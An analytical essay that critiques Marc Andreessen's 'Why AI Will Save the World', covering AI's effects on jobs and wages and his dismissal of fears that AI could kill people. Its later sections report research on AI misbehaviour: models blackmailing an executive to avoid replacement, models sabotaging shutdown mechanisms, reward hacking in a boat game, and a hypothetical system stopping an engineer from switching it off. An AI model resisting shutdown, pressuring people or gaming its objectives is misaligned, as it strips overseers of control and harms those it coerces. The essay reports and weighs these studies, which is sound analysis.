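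The White House invited the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to a meeting on 4 May. On 11 May two committees of the European Parliament approved their version of the AI Act, which included new duties for the makers of general-purpose models. On 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should regulate AI, and suggested licences for the most powerful models. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

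Andreessen's essay came out a week later, in response to the "hysterical freakout" that he said had reached Washington. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, also reported Andreessen's complaint that hysterics now had a much bigger voice than calmer people. Andreessen compared his frustration to what he had felt when he wrote "It's Time to Build".

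Andreessen was right that the alarm had reached Washington, but it had produced only hearings and meetings, and no bill was close to passing. In 2020 he had complained that hospitals lacked masks, but now he was complaining about laws that nobody had passed, while companies were free to build AI and investors were eager to fund it. He could reply that the best time to oppose a bad law is before it passes. Hysteria does not explain the EU's AI Act well, though. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, mainly with ordinary uses in mind, such as software that screens job applicants. The alarm of 2023 influenced the later amendments more than the law itself.

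Hinton's departure also seems to have mattered. Andreessen told Thompson that one reason he had become more vocal was that some of the "doomers" had helped to invent the technology, which led outsiders to trust their predictions about society. He thought this trust was misplaced, and gave the example of the nuclear physicists who had campaigned against nuclear weapons and nuclear power. He said they were very good at physics but "catastrophically bad" at predicting its effects on society.

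Thompson asked Andreessen what he would say to people who thought the same of him. Andreessen accepted that he was only one voice among many, and added that at least he wasn't the one forecasting doom. But he had just made a social forecast of his own, writing that AI might bring the most dramatic and sustained economic boom of all time. His point about experts is also weaker for Hinton than for the physicists, because part of Hinton's worry is a technical question within his field, whether AI systems could become more intelligent than people and escape human control.

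### Was it like the pandemic?

Andreessen saw the alarm about AI as the same kind of hysteria he had seen in the pandemic. In his account, the pandemic hysteria began with the charge that worrying about the virus was racist. He thought a16z was the first American company to take the virus seriously. It put up signs asking visitors not to shake hands, and news outlets suggested that this was xenophobic. By April or May 2020, he said, the two political sides had swapped positions, and people who had opposed controls now demanded them. He concluded that panic makes people worse at reasoning, and gave witch burnings and the rise of Nazism as earlier examples.

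This comparison is useful because it shows how rules can outlast the reasons for them. Shops kept the stickers telling customers to stand six feet apart long after researchers had concluded that the virus travelled through the air. In the podcast *Uncontrolled Spread* (Gottlieb, Agarwala and colleagues, 2021), Andreessen and two of his partners talked with a former head of the American drug regulator about how badly officials had turned science into policy on such points. A government that regulates AI in a hurry could make the same mistake, and might find it just as hard to admit.

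The firm's signs against handshakes, however, weaken Andreessen's argument. In February 2020 a16z was in the minority that prepared for something most people thought unlikely, and it was mocked for overreacting. It was right to be alarmed, though wrong about how the virus spread. An AI researcher who signed the extinction statement could claim to be in the same position. Andreessen had also opened "It's Time to Build" by blaming Western institutions for being unprepared "despite many prior warnings", yet in 2023 he wanted people to ignore some warnings about AI.

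Thompson agreed with Andreessen that in the pandemic people had imagined the worst case and then demanded proof that it wouldn't happen. He preferred to start from what is probably true. But he also gave the opposing argument, that starting from the worst case can be reasonable. He said it was easy to look back calmly because the pandemic "ended up not being a big deal", and that people might judge the response differently if hundreds of millions had died. His description understates the pandemic, which the World Health Organization estimates caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

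Andreessen never really answered this challenge. He repeated that hysteria damages rational thought, which is true, but people can prepare for a disaster without being hysterical. Homeowners insure against fire, although their houses will probably not burn down, because they weigh the size of the loss as well as its likelihood.

Some invented numbers illustrate the same reasoning. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and removes a one in 10,000 chance of losing $100 trillion, very roughly what the world economy produces in a year. On average it saves $10 billion, so it is worth buying. If the chance is one in a million, it saves only $100 million, far less than it costs. The argument therefore depends on the probability, which is where AI and pandemics differ most. Pandemics have happened many times, so researchers can estimate how often they occur and how many people they kill. AI has never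 caused a catastrophe on that scale, and researchers' estimates of the chance of one vary enormously. Andreessen could fairly say that a policy should not rest on a number nobody can check, but that doesn't make the number zero, and he gave Thompson no estimate of his own.

Andreessen argued that precaution has downsides of its own, and his main example was nuclear power. He said the German Greens invented the precautionary principle in the 1970s to oppose it, and that Germany was now closing its reactors, burning coal and rapidly raising its emissions. Some of this is wrong. The principle came out of West German environmental policy in the early 1970s, before the Green party existed, and Germany's emissions fell in both 2022 and 2023. But Germany did close its last reactors in April 2023 while it was still burning a lot of coal, and its emissions would probably have been lower if it had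 kept them. The example is a reason to consider the downsides of a precaution before adopting it.

### Publication and promotion

Andreessen posted "Why AI Will Save the World" on the a16z website on 6 June 2023, and Fortune covered it that evening. The Free Press, an online publication founded by the journalist Bari Weiss, ran a version titled *AI Will Save the World*. This version has a new opening, which describes a familiar "tango" between pessimists and optimists whenever a new technology appears, with the pessimists founding non-profits, publishing papers and lobbying Congress.

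Andreessen then spent much of June on podcasts other than the firm's own. He discussed the essay on Twitter with Anton Troynikov, the founder of the AI database company Chroma, and took questions from a select audience of AI entrepreneurs. Moment of Zen re-released the recording as *Marc Andreessen and Anton Troynikov on Why AI Will Save the World*. In another episode, published on the blog of Joe Lonsdale, who is also a venture capitalist, Andreessen gave the optimistic case for AI at a University of Austin event. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) also mentions appearances with the podcasters Lex Fridman and Sam Harris.

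Many of these hosts were sympathetic, and Thompson admitted during his interview that he was probably not putting up the best defence of the other side. Harris, by contrast, had been warning about the dangers of advanced AI since at least 2016, and he called his episode with Andreessen "Debating the Future of AI".

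## Will AI raise jobs and wages, as the 2023 essay promises?

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) defines AI as the use of mathematics and software to teach computers to understand, combine and generate knowledge in roughly the way people do. He calls it a computer program like any other, which people own and control. He then describes what AI could improve, asks why people are panicking, and sorts their fears into five risks: AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four and accepts the last. He adds the danger that China will win the race to develop AI, and finishes with a plan for companies and governments.

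### More intelligence for everyone

Andreessen bases his optimism on research into human intelligence. He says the best-validated finding in social science is that smarter people do better in almost every part of life, including school, income, health, lifespan, creativity and parenting. He also credits intelligence with raising living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. He reasons that if AI extends human intelligence, it should improve all these things further.

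Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor that is infinitely patient, compassionate and knowledgeable. Alan Jacobs, in his hostile marginal notes on the essay, found this hard to reconcile with its description of AI as a program like any other. Andreessen also promises every adult an assistant that doubles as coach and therapist. Scientists, artists, doctors and generals would have assistants too, and he expects the generals' better decisions to reduce deaths in war. He concludes that developing AI is a moral obligation.

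The 10,000-fold figure for the rise in living standards is far too high. Economic historians usually put the rise in income per person in the richest countries at roughly thirty- to fiftyfold. The research on intelligence is real, but psychologists in the field compare people with one another, and some of the advantage they find comes from outranking others. A law firm with ten places hires the ten best applicants, and it would still hire only ten if every applicant had the same AI assistant. Andreessen's case is strongest in medicine and science, where rank matters much less because a discovery helps everybody.

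The AI tutor the essay promises is plausible, but patience and knowledge aren't enough to make it a good one. In a trial with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey, those who practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved more practice problems than pupils without a chatbot, but scored 17% worse than them after losing access to it. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers mostly avoided this harm.

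### Two reasons not to worry about jobs

Andreessen treats the fear that machines will take all the jobs as a panic that returns with every new technology. It arose over outsourcing in the 2000s and robots in the 2010s, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. The growth in jobs is weak evidence because the population also grew, but the rise in wages supports his view.

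Andreessen attributes the fear that AI will destroy jobs to the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work machines do is lost to people. He argues that when a new technology lets a company make the same goods with less labour, prices fall and customers spend the savings on other things. Companies then hire people to make those things, including people whom machines have replaced. He says wages rise too, because technology makes workers more productive and employers pay according to marginal productivity, the value that one more worker adds. If one employer won't pay a more productive worker more, a rival will. He concludes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will".

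Most economists accept the first part of this argument. Jacobs conceded that Andreessen was at last addressing the question, sometimes effectively, but pointed out that technology does destroy particular jobs and asked whether the new ones would be as satisfying. Andreessen's 2011 essay acknowledged that some workers would be stranded, but his 2023 essay included no such warning.

Three months before the essay, Marc Andreessen had given a different reason not to worry about jobs. *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, published in his newsletter, returned to his 2020 contrast between manufactured goods, which get cheaper, and housing, education and health care, which get more expensive. He now said prices rose in the expensive sectors because regulation and cartels kept technology out. He expected a wall-sized television to cost $100 and a four-year degree $1 million. The expensive sectors would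 therefore grow to nearly the whole economy, and AI would be illegal in them. On this view AI could not raise overall unemployment even if the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, had been right that machines destroy jobs.

*Followup To Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* tells readers that most jobs are "totally safe from AI, regardless of how good AI gets", and that this is terrible for them as consumers.

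The March argument is too strong, because American regulators had already authorised more than 500 medical devices that use AI. Lee (2023), in *Why I'm not worried about AI causing mass unemployment*, agreed with Andreessen about jobs but thought that health care, education and housing had changed little because the physical world is complicated, and not mainly because of regulation. If Lee is right, jobs in those sectors are safe only until machines can handle the physical world.

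### Where the customers' money goes

An example shows how far the June argument holds. Suppose an industry has 100 workers who each make 1,000 units a year. At $100 per unit, the industry's 100,000 units sell for $10 million, or $100,000 per worker. A new tool then doubles each worker's output, and competition halves the price to $50.

The number of workers the industry still needs depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity stays constant, halving the price multiplies sales by 2 to the power of the elasticity. Each worker now produces twice as much, so the industry needs half as many workers per unit.

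| Price elasticity | Units sold | Customers spend | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 141,000 | $7.1 million | about 71 |
| 1 | 200,000 | $10 million | 100 |
| 1.5 | about 283,000 | $14.1 million | about 141 |

American farming resembles the low-elasticity case. About four in ten American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than two in a hundred do now, because people don't eat several times as much when food gets cheaper. Cotton weaving was closer to the high-elasticity case for much of the nineteenth century. Machines took over nearly all the labour in a yard of cloth, but people bought so much more cloth that the mills hired more weavers.

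Where elasticity is 0.5, customers save about $2.9 million and 29 workers lose their jobs. If customers spend the savings in other industries that also sell $100,000 worth of goods per worker, those industries need about 29 more people, so total employment doesn't change. Andreessen makes this point against the lump-of-labour fallacy, and it is correct. But the same reasoning applies to job gains. Where elasticity is 1.5, customers spend $4.1 million less elsewhere, so the industry gains 41 workers and other industries lose 41. The argument is a good reason not to expect mass unemployment, but it doesn't support the record job growth he forecast.

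The same example weakens Andreessen's claim about wages, because he counts the gain twice, as lower prices and as higher pay. Each worker now makes 2,000 units that sell for $50, so each still brings in $100,000, and the employer has no more money to pay them. The whole gain has gone to customers. All workers are a little better off because their pay buys more, but the people using the new tool get no special raise. If the employer kept the price at $100 instead, it could afford higher wages, but customers would save nothing to spend on other things.

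The example also assumes that other industries can expand, which Andreessen had denied in March. AI might quickly take over customer service, programming and marketing, where few rules stand in the way, while housing remains as restricted as he says. People would then spend some of their savings competing for the existing homes. Rents would rise, few builders would find work, and the customer service staff would still need new jobs. Andreessen could reply that jobs are safe if regulation keeps AI out and multiply if it lets AI in, but that doesn't cover an economy where AI enters some industries while others stay restricted.

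### If a machine can do the work for $5

Andreessen addresses the hardest objection, that AI might replace all human labour. He answers that productivity would then soar, prices would fall almost to zero, and demand would surge. In his view, entrepreneurs would hire as many people and use as much AI as they could to meet that demand. If AI took those new jobs too, the cycle would repeat.

Andreessen's own theory of wages gives a reason to doubt that AI will raise them. Suppose a machine can do an hour of some job for $5. No employer will pay a person more than $5 for that hour, because the employer can rent another machine instead. More demand won't raise the wage, because employers will rent more machines to meet it. New industries won't raise it either if machines can do their work for $5 an hour. There may be no limit to the work people want done, and everybody may be able to find a job,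 but those jobs would pay $5 an hour or less.

The wage could stay higher if machines were scarce, because owners would rent them to whoever paid most. If a machine could earn $200 an hour in drug research, its owner wouldn't rent it out to answer telephones for $5. Employers would have to offer about $200 an hour for a machine to do that work, so people could be paid much more than $5 to do it. Economists call this comparative advantage. It protects wages only while demand for machine time is well above supply, and owners have a strong incentive to build more machines.

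Andreessen gave another answer in October 2025, when he said that even if AI did take the jobs, the result would be "hyper-deflation of prices", with things that once cost $100 selling for a penny (quoted in Fortune, 2025). A low wage does matter less if it buys a lot, but prices would not all fall together.

If somebody's pay drops from $50 an hour to $5 while machine-made goods get 90% cheaper, they can buy as many of those goods as before. But a rent of $2,000 a month would take 400 hours of work instead of 40, and a full-time month has only about 170. Rents might fall if most tenants were poorer, but land is limited and the owners of the machines would want it too. Housing is one of the sectors where Andreessen expects technology to affect prices least.

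### Who owns the machines?

If machines did most of the work, the income from it would go to whoever owned them. Andreessen calls the fear that AI's owners will take everything a fallacy of Karl Marx's. He argues that the owner of a technology gets richest by selling it to as many people as possible. His example is Elon Musk, who first sold an expensive Tesla sports car and used the money to make cheaper cars. He says Microsoft and Google already let people use advanced AI for free because they are greedy and want the largest possible market. He concludes that customers will end up with most of the value.

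The history of technology mostly supports Andreessen on this. He links to a summary of research by the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created. But competition matters, and Andreessen himself says his argument assumes a free market.

Even so, Andreessen doesn't answer the worry he set out to address, which was about who would earn an income and own the wealth. He replies that everybody will get to use the product. But a cleaner can use a free chatbot while its owners become billionaires, and Andreessen notes that selling cars to everyone made Musk the richest man in the world. Nordhaus was also measuring a world in which most people lived on wages. A customer who gets most of the benefit of a cheaper service may still be worse off if the same technology has halved their pay.

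The richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. Pension funds spread some of the gains more widely, including through firms like a16z, but people with no pension or savings get none. In 2023 Andreessen proposed nothing to change this, and in his March follow-up he dismissed a universal basic income, joking that workers in regulated industries already had one.

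Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had pressed Andreessen on venture capital, later took up the missing question with the economist Philip Trammell. Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* summarises their argument that once machines can fully substitute for workers, wealth will concentrate among whoever was richest at the time, and that only a worldwide progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality. Ben Thompson thought the logic sound but doubted the conclusion, partly because people would still want human-made things and human company. He is probably right that some such work would survive, but its pay would depend on how much the owners of the machines wanted to spend on it.

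Andreessen attributes inequality to housing, education and health care, where he thinks governments have kept technology out. He has a point about housing. The economist Matthew Rognlie found in 2015 that housing accounted for nearly all the long-run rise in capital's share of income in large rich countries. But Rognlie was studying a period when machines could not replace most workers.

### What has happened to young workers

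The most detailed evidence so far comes from the American payroll records of the company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, in a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, then divided the occupations into five groups.

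They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the others, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

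Companies mostly produced this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. Workers left their jobs less often than before in both exposed and unexposed occupations. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

Andreessen's forecast has done worst on pay. He expected workers to earn higher wages by using AI, and there is still no sign of this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between occupations exposed to AI and those that were not. Among people who stayed with the same firm, real pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed occupations. Their data did not include bonuses or shares, which matter a lot in well-paid jobs, so they may have missed some gains.

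The study acknowledges that it can't settle whether AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and accounting for this halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 points to 9. Exposed jobs also boomed during the pandemic, but by November 2022 they had returned to their relative position of 2018 and 2019, so the later fall is more than a correction of that boom.

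The firms in the data are also larger than average. A national survey shows a gap of only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data, and the smaller gap can't be distinguished from zero. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%*, the same researchers added that their estimates had become more sensitive to how they account for firm-wide changes in hiring.

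Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation flawed and suggested rising interest rates as an alternative. Millet is Google's chief economist. The Stanford researchers tested the interest-rate explanation with a measure of how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and their estimate barely changed.

Remote work is a more serious rival explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They argue that companies prefer experienced people because beginners are harder to supervise and train when they work from home. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the same jobs that AI can help with, so a study that looks at only one of these factors may attribute the effects of both to it.

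When Lambert and Schindler looked at remote work and AI separately, high exposure to either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires going to juniors. When they looked at both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often disappeared. The timing supports their finding, since junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, writing in Liberty Street Economics, also found that youth unemployment started rising before AI spread and that remote work had contributed meaningfully to the rise. Temple University economist Joshua Mask (2026) found lower pay for new workers in jobs suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI.

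Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the test on their payroll data, following Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a decline. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and job adverts. Remote work also does not obviously explain why the losses were concentrated where AI does the task itself, or why the gap was still growing in 2026. AI and remote work have probably both hurt young workers, but nobody has yet measured AI's share reliably.

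Studies of wages and hours also conflict. Lambert and Schindler describe one in which Azar and colleagues found that average wages at exposed firms fell 4.5% and starting pay for juniors fell 6.3%. They also describe a Danish study in which Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT. The Danish study has the advantage of measuring use directly, but it covers an early period when the models were much weaker.

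So far the evidence fits neither the mass unemployment that Andreessen mocked nor the boom he predicted. He did say the boom depended on AI spreading freely, and it may need more time. But his argument was about the total number of jobs, which can hold steady while fewer people in their early twenties get a first job.

### What Andreessen said in 2026

Andreessen has not softened his view. *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce* (Angelo, 2026) reported in March that he thought companies were 75% overstaffed and were using AI as a "silver bullet excuse" to cut jobs. In April, according to Digital Today, he wrote on X that stories of AI job losses were "all fake" and predicted a "massive job boom". A month later, *The AI job apocalypse is 'unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that a16z as a firm was making the same case.

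The payroll data partly support Andreessen's claim that companies use AI as an excuse for layoffs. If AI were behind the layoffs, more people should be leaving jobs exposed to it, and they aren't. But he was answering a claim about dismissals, and the damage appears in hiring, which companies can cut without announcing or explaining it. His figure for overstaffing is also hard to reconcile with his 2023 argument. If companies employ that many people they don't need, they can't be matching pay very closely to what each worker adds.

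Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, criticized Andreessen's talk of a boom, contrasting it with Meta's decision in May to cut 8,000 jobs and Intuit's to cut about 17% of its staff. It also reported that he had bluntly explained on a podcast why AI was superior to human workers. On Joe Rogan's podcast the same month, he described AI more as extending people's abilities than as replacing them (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*). Companies can use AI either way, and the Stanford researchers found that the difference mattered a great deal to young workers.

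Andreessen has added an argument since 2023. In *Marc Andreessen*, an interview for Lenny's Newsletter, he said AI was arriving at the perfect moment, as populations shrink and productivity growth slows. This is probably his best reason for thinking that the economy as a whole will cope, because a country with fewer workers has more use for machines. But a shrinking population will take longer to help the people in the payroll data. American births peaked in 2007, so without a change in immigration the number of 22-year-olds looking for a first job will not start to fall until about 2030.

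## Does the essay refute the fear that AI could kill people?

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", meaning that it credits a machine with something only living things have. He reasons as follows:

- Animals and people have goals, and sometimes kill for them, because their ancestors spent billions of years competing to survive.
- AI did not evolve. It is mathematics and code, which people build, own, use and control.
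- AI therefore has no goals and wants nothing, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

Andreessen also argues that the fear is unscientific, because the people who hold it can't name an observation that would prove them wrong. In a June 2023 Stratechery interview with Ben Thompson, he also objected to two ideas that worried researchers rely on. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. The precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a risky technology.

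Some of the criticism came from people who share Andreessen's interests or his conclusion. In Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a fellow venture investor nominated his sentence about AI not being alive for a prize for packing the most questionable assumptions into the fewest words. The investor also called that sentence the only thing Andreessen says about whether AI could kill people, which is a little unfair, since his points about evolution and testing also address the question. Alan Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he complained in his margin notes that Andreessen had no rational answer to people who do see one.

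### What evolution explains

Thompson suggested that chimpanzees might once have told each other not to worry about humans getting smarter, and now they live in zoos. Andreessen answered that humans and chimpanzees evolved through a long fight for survival, which left them "wired for combat". He argued that engineers build AI as a tool, so it contains only what they design into it. In his view, the doomers imagine a machine that behaves as if it had been through four billion years of violence.

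Andreessen is right that a machine need not share human urges, and films about robots that resent their makers are a poor guide to the risk. But evolution also gave people sympathy and a reluctance to kill. If a machine has no urge to dominate because it never evolved, then by the same reasoning it should also lack those restraints.

The researchers Andreessen is answering mostly don't assume that AI would have an urge to conquer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others argue that systems with very different goals would have reasons to take the same intermediate steps. Suppose a company tells an AI system to keep its website online. The site will go down if an engineer switches the system off, so a system that plans ahead has a reason to stop the engineer, even without a fear of death. Extra money and computers would also help with nearly any task. Sam Harris, who debated Andreessen that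 June, had made a similar point in a 2016 talk by describing how people treat ants. We destroy their nests without a thought when we want to put up a building, even though we don't hate them.

Language models did not evolve, but they also learn from an enormous amount of writing by people who did, and that writing is full of ambition, jealousy and self-defence. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. When Thompson mentioned his own strange encounter with Sydney, Andreessen described a meme in which a monstrous AI can't understand why a human isn't afraid of it, and the human tells it to write an email. The joke was fair in 2023, when a chatbot could do little except produce text, but imitated jealousy matters more once the same kind of software can send emails itself.

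### How a machine can have a goal without being alive

If having a goal means feeling a desire, AI may well have none, and nobody knows how to check. But researchers say a system pursues a goal if it chooses actions according to where they lead and finds another way when something blocks it. A chess program does this. It will give up its queen to reach checkmate, and if its opponent stops one attack, it looks for another. The program is no more alive than a toaster, but it can beat the people who wrote it.

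Andreessen's claim that AI contains only what people design into it fits an old chess program better than modern AI. Engineers today don't write most of a system's behaviour. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, give it tasks and score the results. An algorithm then changes the numbers slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After many rounds, the system scores well on the measure the engineers chose, using whatever behaviour the process happened to find.

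Two experiments from before the essay show how an AI system's behaviour can differ from what its engineers intended. In 2016 OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets repeatedly, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored about 20% higher than human players without finishing the race. Langosco and colleagues later trained a system on a game where a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the end. It had learned to play skilfully, but its goal was to reach the end of the level rather than the coin.

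Training a language model minimises a measure of its errors, but the coin experiment shows that a finished system can pursue something other than what its training measured. A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast site was therefore not quite right to argue that this measure plainly gives language models a goal. The distinction makes Andreessen's position harder to defend, because developers can't infer a system's goals from the instructions they gave the training algorithm.

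Andreessen told Thompson that anyone can understand what AI is, since textbooks explain the mathematics. Textbooks do explain the arithmetic, but reading them doesn't let anyone predict what a particular model, with its billions of trained numbers, will do in a new situation. Researchers can still interpret only parts of a large model.

Another reader on the same site defended the category-error argument better than Andreessen did. This reader wrote that AI is a name for programs that run statistical models, and that being able to imagine one that escapes human control doesn't show that anyone could build it. The reader compared regulating AI on that basis to regulating lasers in case somebody makes one that burns through the Earth's core. This was a reasonable challenge in 2023, when much of the evidence came from games. But physicists can explain why nobody will build that laser. Brains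 are physical objects, and nobody has a comparable reason why machines can't become more capable than people. The possibility of such a machine doesn't tell us how soon it might come, though people worried about AI often write as if it did.

### Are people in control?

Andreessen describes AI as built, owned, used and controlled by people, as if all four were equally settled. Nobody disputes that people build and own AI, but the worried researchers doubt that people will keep control of it as it gets more capable. By using human control as a premise, he assumes the answer to their question.

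People can lose control of a machine they own. In August 2012, a faulty program at the American trading firm Knight Capital bought and sold shares for about 45 minutes and lost roughly $440 million. People had written the program, the firm owned it, and everyone there wanted it to stop. The program had no desires, but it lost so much money that the firm needed a rescue within days.

In *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*, his reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Dwarkesh Patel wrote that the people who built Chernobyl did not want it to melt down, and that AI is "potentially more powerful than any human". He also cited the virus laboratory in Wuhan. That example assumes the pandemic began with a leak there, which nobody has established, but the Chernobyl example is enough to make his point.

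One of Patel's readers objected that Andreessen had only promised AI that augments human intelligence, not AI that exceeds it. But Andreessen expects AI to help cure all diseases and reach the stars, and he predicts that it will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world". That would make it very different from the toaster he compares it to, and people's ability to correct it would matter more as it took control of more things.

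Jacobs also questioned the claim that people control AI. He noted that language models had invented court decisions and presented them as real, which no one had designed them to do, and that people had so far been lucky that such surprises had not been tragic. An invented court case is much less serious than a lethal machine, but it does show that companies were already selling systems whose behaviour they could not fully predict.

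AI could also harm people even if they kept control of each machine. Another commenter compared AI with nuclear weapons, noting that a government can control its own bombs without controlling the arms race they create. Andreessen's argument doesn't cover this case because he treats a machine's motives as the only possible source of catastrophe.

### Would a genius care only about paperclips?

In Bostrom's best-known example, somebody asks a very capable AI to make paperclips and sets no other limits, and it uses up everything on Earth to make more. Butterick concludes from this story, in *Domination*, that an AI doesn't have to become evil or sentient to cause a disaster, since the harm can be a side effect of some other goal. Butterick also concludes that this kind of failure happens more easily than a machine developing a will of its own, because it needs only a simple human error.

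Andreessen told Thompson that the paperclip story contradicts itself. The machine must be clever enough to evade every control, make its own chips, generate its own power and manipulate people, yet so stupid that it only wants paperclips. He thinks a machine that clever would see that paperclips are not all that matters.

His objection treats a strange goal as a lack of intelligence. Intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is skill at working out how to get something, and it doesn't settle what is worth getting. Intelligent people understand that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but they don't feel bound by that and use contraception anyway. A machine could likewise understand that its makers would be horrified by a world full of paperclips, without their horror giving it any reason to stop.

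The paperclip objection also conflicts with the argument about evolution. There, Andreessen says that AI can be brilliant and still have no will of its own, because it has only what people designed into it. Yet his paperclip objection assumes that a brilliant AI would reject the goal people gave it in favour of something more sensible. If intelligence brings its own goals, the toaster comparison fails, and if it doesn't, a brilliant machine could pursue a foolish goal. Thompson saw the difficulty and asked whether Andreessen was making his own orthogonality argument, that a machine can be highly intelligent and have no drive. Andreessen replied that the doomers' theory resembles the Marxist idea of false consciousness, because you have to believe that the machine won't behave as you would expect normal people to, although he had just argued the same thing himself.

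Thompson offered a more consistent version of the argument. He suggested that human drives come mostly from older parts of the brain, while intelligence comes from the neocortex, which evolved later. AI might therefore be like a neocortex by itself, which would answer questions well but have no drives of its own. That describes a chatbot reasonably well, but companies now train AI to carry out long tasks, which means training it to keep pursuing a goal.

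Andreessen's argument from chatbots is his best one here. He said anyone could disprove the idea of an AI incapable of moral reasoning by having a moral argument with GPT or Bard, which were already very good at it. This weakens the original paperclip story, which Bostrom first told in 2003, when getting a machine to grasp what people mean looked very hard. Today's models understand that somebody who asks for paperclips doesn't want the planet destroyed, so misunderstanding now looks like a less likely route to disaster.

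A model that can reason about morality may not act on it, though. In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests of 16 leading models from several developers. The researchers placed each model in an invented company, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models blackmailed him, with Claude Opus 4 doing so in 96% of runs. Some noted in their reasoning that this was unethical and did it anyway. The set-up was contrived and left the models few other options, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. But in these tests, models often broke a moral rule they could state when it conflicted with a goal.

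### Can anybody test the fear?

Andreessen asks the people he calls true believers what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone will know when AI is getting into a danger zone. He says they mostly reply, "You can't prove it won't happen!" He told Thompson that he had read Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and found extrapolations billions of years into the future that didn't resemble engineering at all.

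The complaint about Bostrom's book has some force, because he wrote it before modern language models existed and reasoned about idealised machines. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, but researchers can check smaller claims that make up the fear of AI, such as whether trained systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend or resist being switched off. Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor meltdown in a similar way, by testing the valves, pumps and alarms and working out how the failures could combine.

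Researchers have tested the claim that an AI might resist being switched off, with mixed results. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in May 2025 that an OpenAI model sometimes sabotaged the mechanism meant to shut it down. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the behaviour disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown came first. Palisade ran more tests and reported that some newer models still interfered, even when plainly told not to. The question remains open, but the claim is not a conspiracy theory, because other researchers can test it and find evidence against it.

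Andreessen's most useful question was how we would know we were entering a danger zone, and in 2023 few people had a good answer. Three months after the essay, Anthropic published a policy listing abilities that would require stricter safeguards if a model showed them, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own. The companies set these limits themselves and can change them, so the limits are weaker than Andreessen's standard implies. But they are specific enough for an outsider to notice when a model crosses one.

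Thompson in turn asked what would count against Andreessen's position. Andreessen responded by asking whether today's systems were seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of the Earth. They weren't, but that is evidence only about the systems of June 2023. His essay claims that no AI anyone could build will ever develop goals of its own. In principle, one clear counterexample would disprove that.

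### Build first, find the problems later

Andreessen thinks people have an excellent record of building new technology, testing it, finding out what is wrong with it and containing the risk. He told Thompson that if people had demanded proof of safety for fire, the wheel or gunpowder, they would still be doing awful physical labour and far more of their children would die. He also argues in the essay that precaution against AI could itself be violent, since some people who fear AI have proposed airstrikes on data centres.

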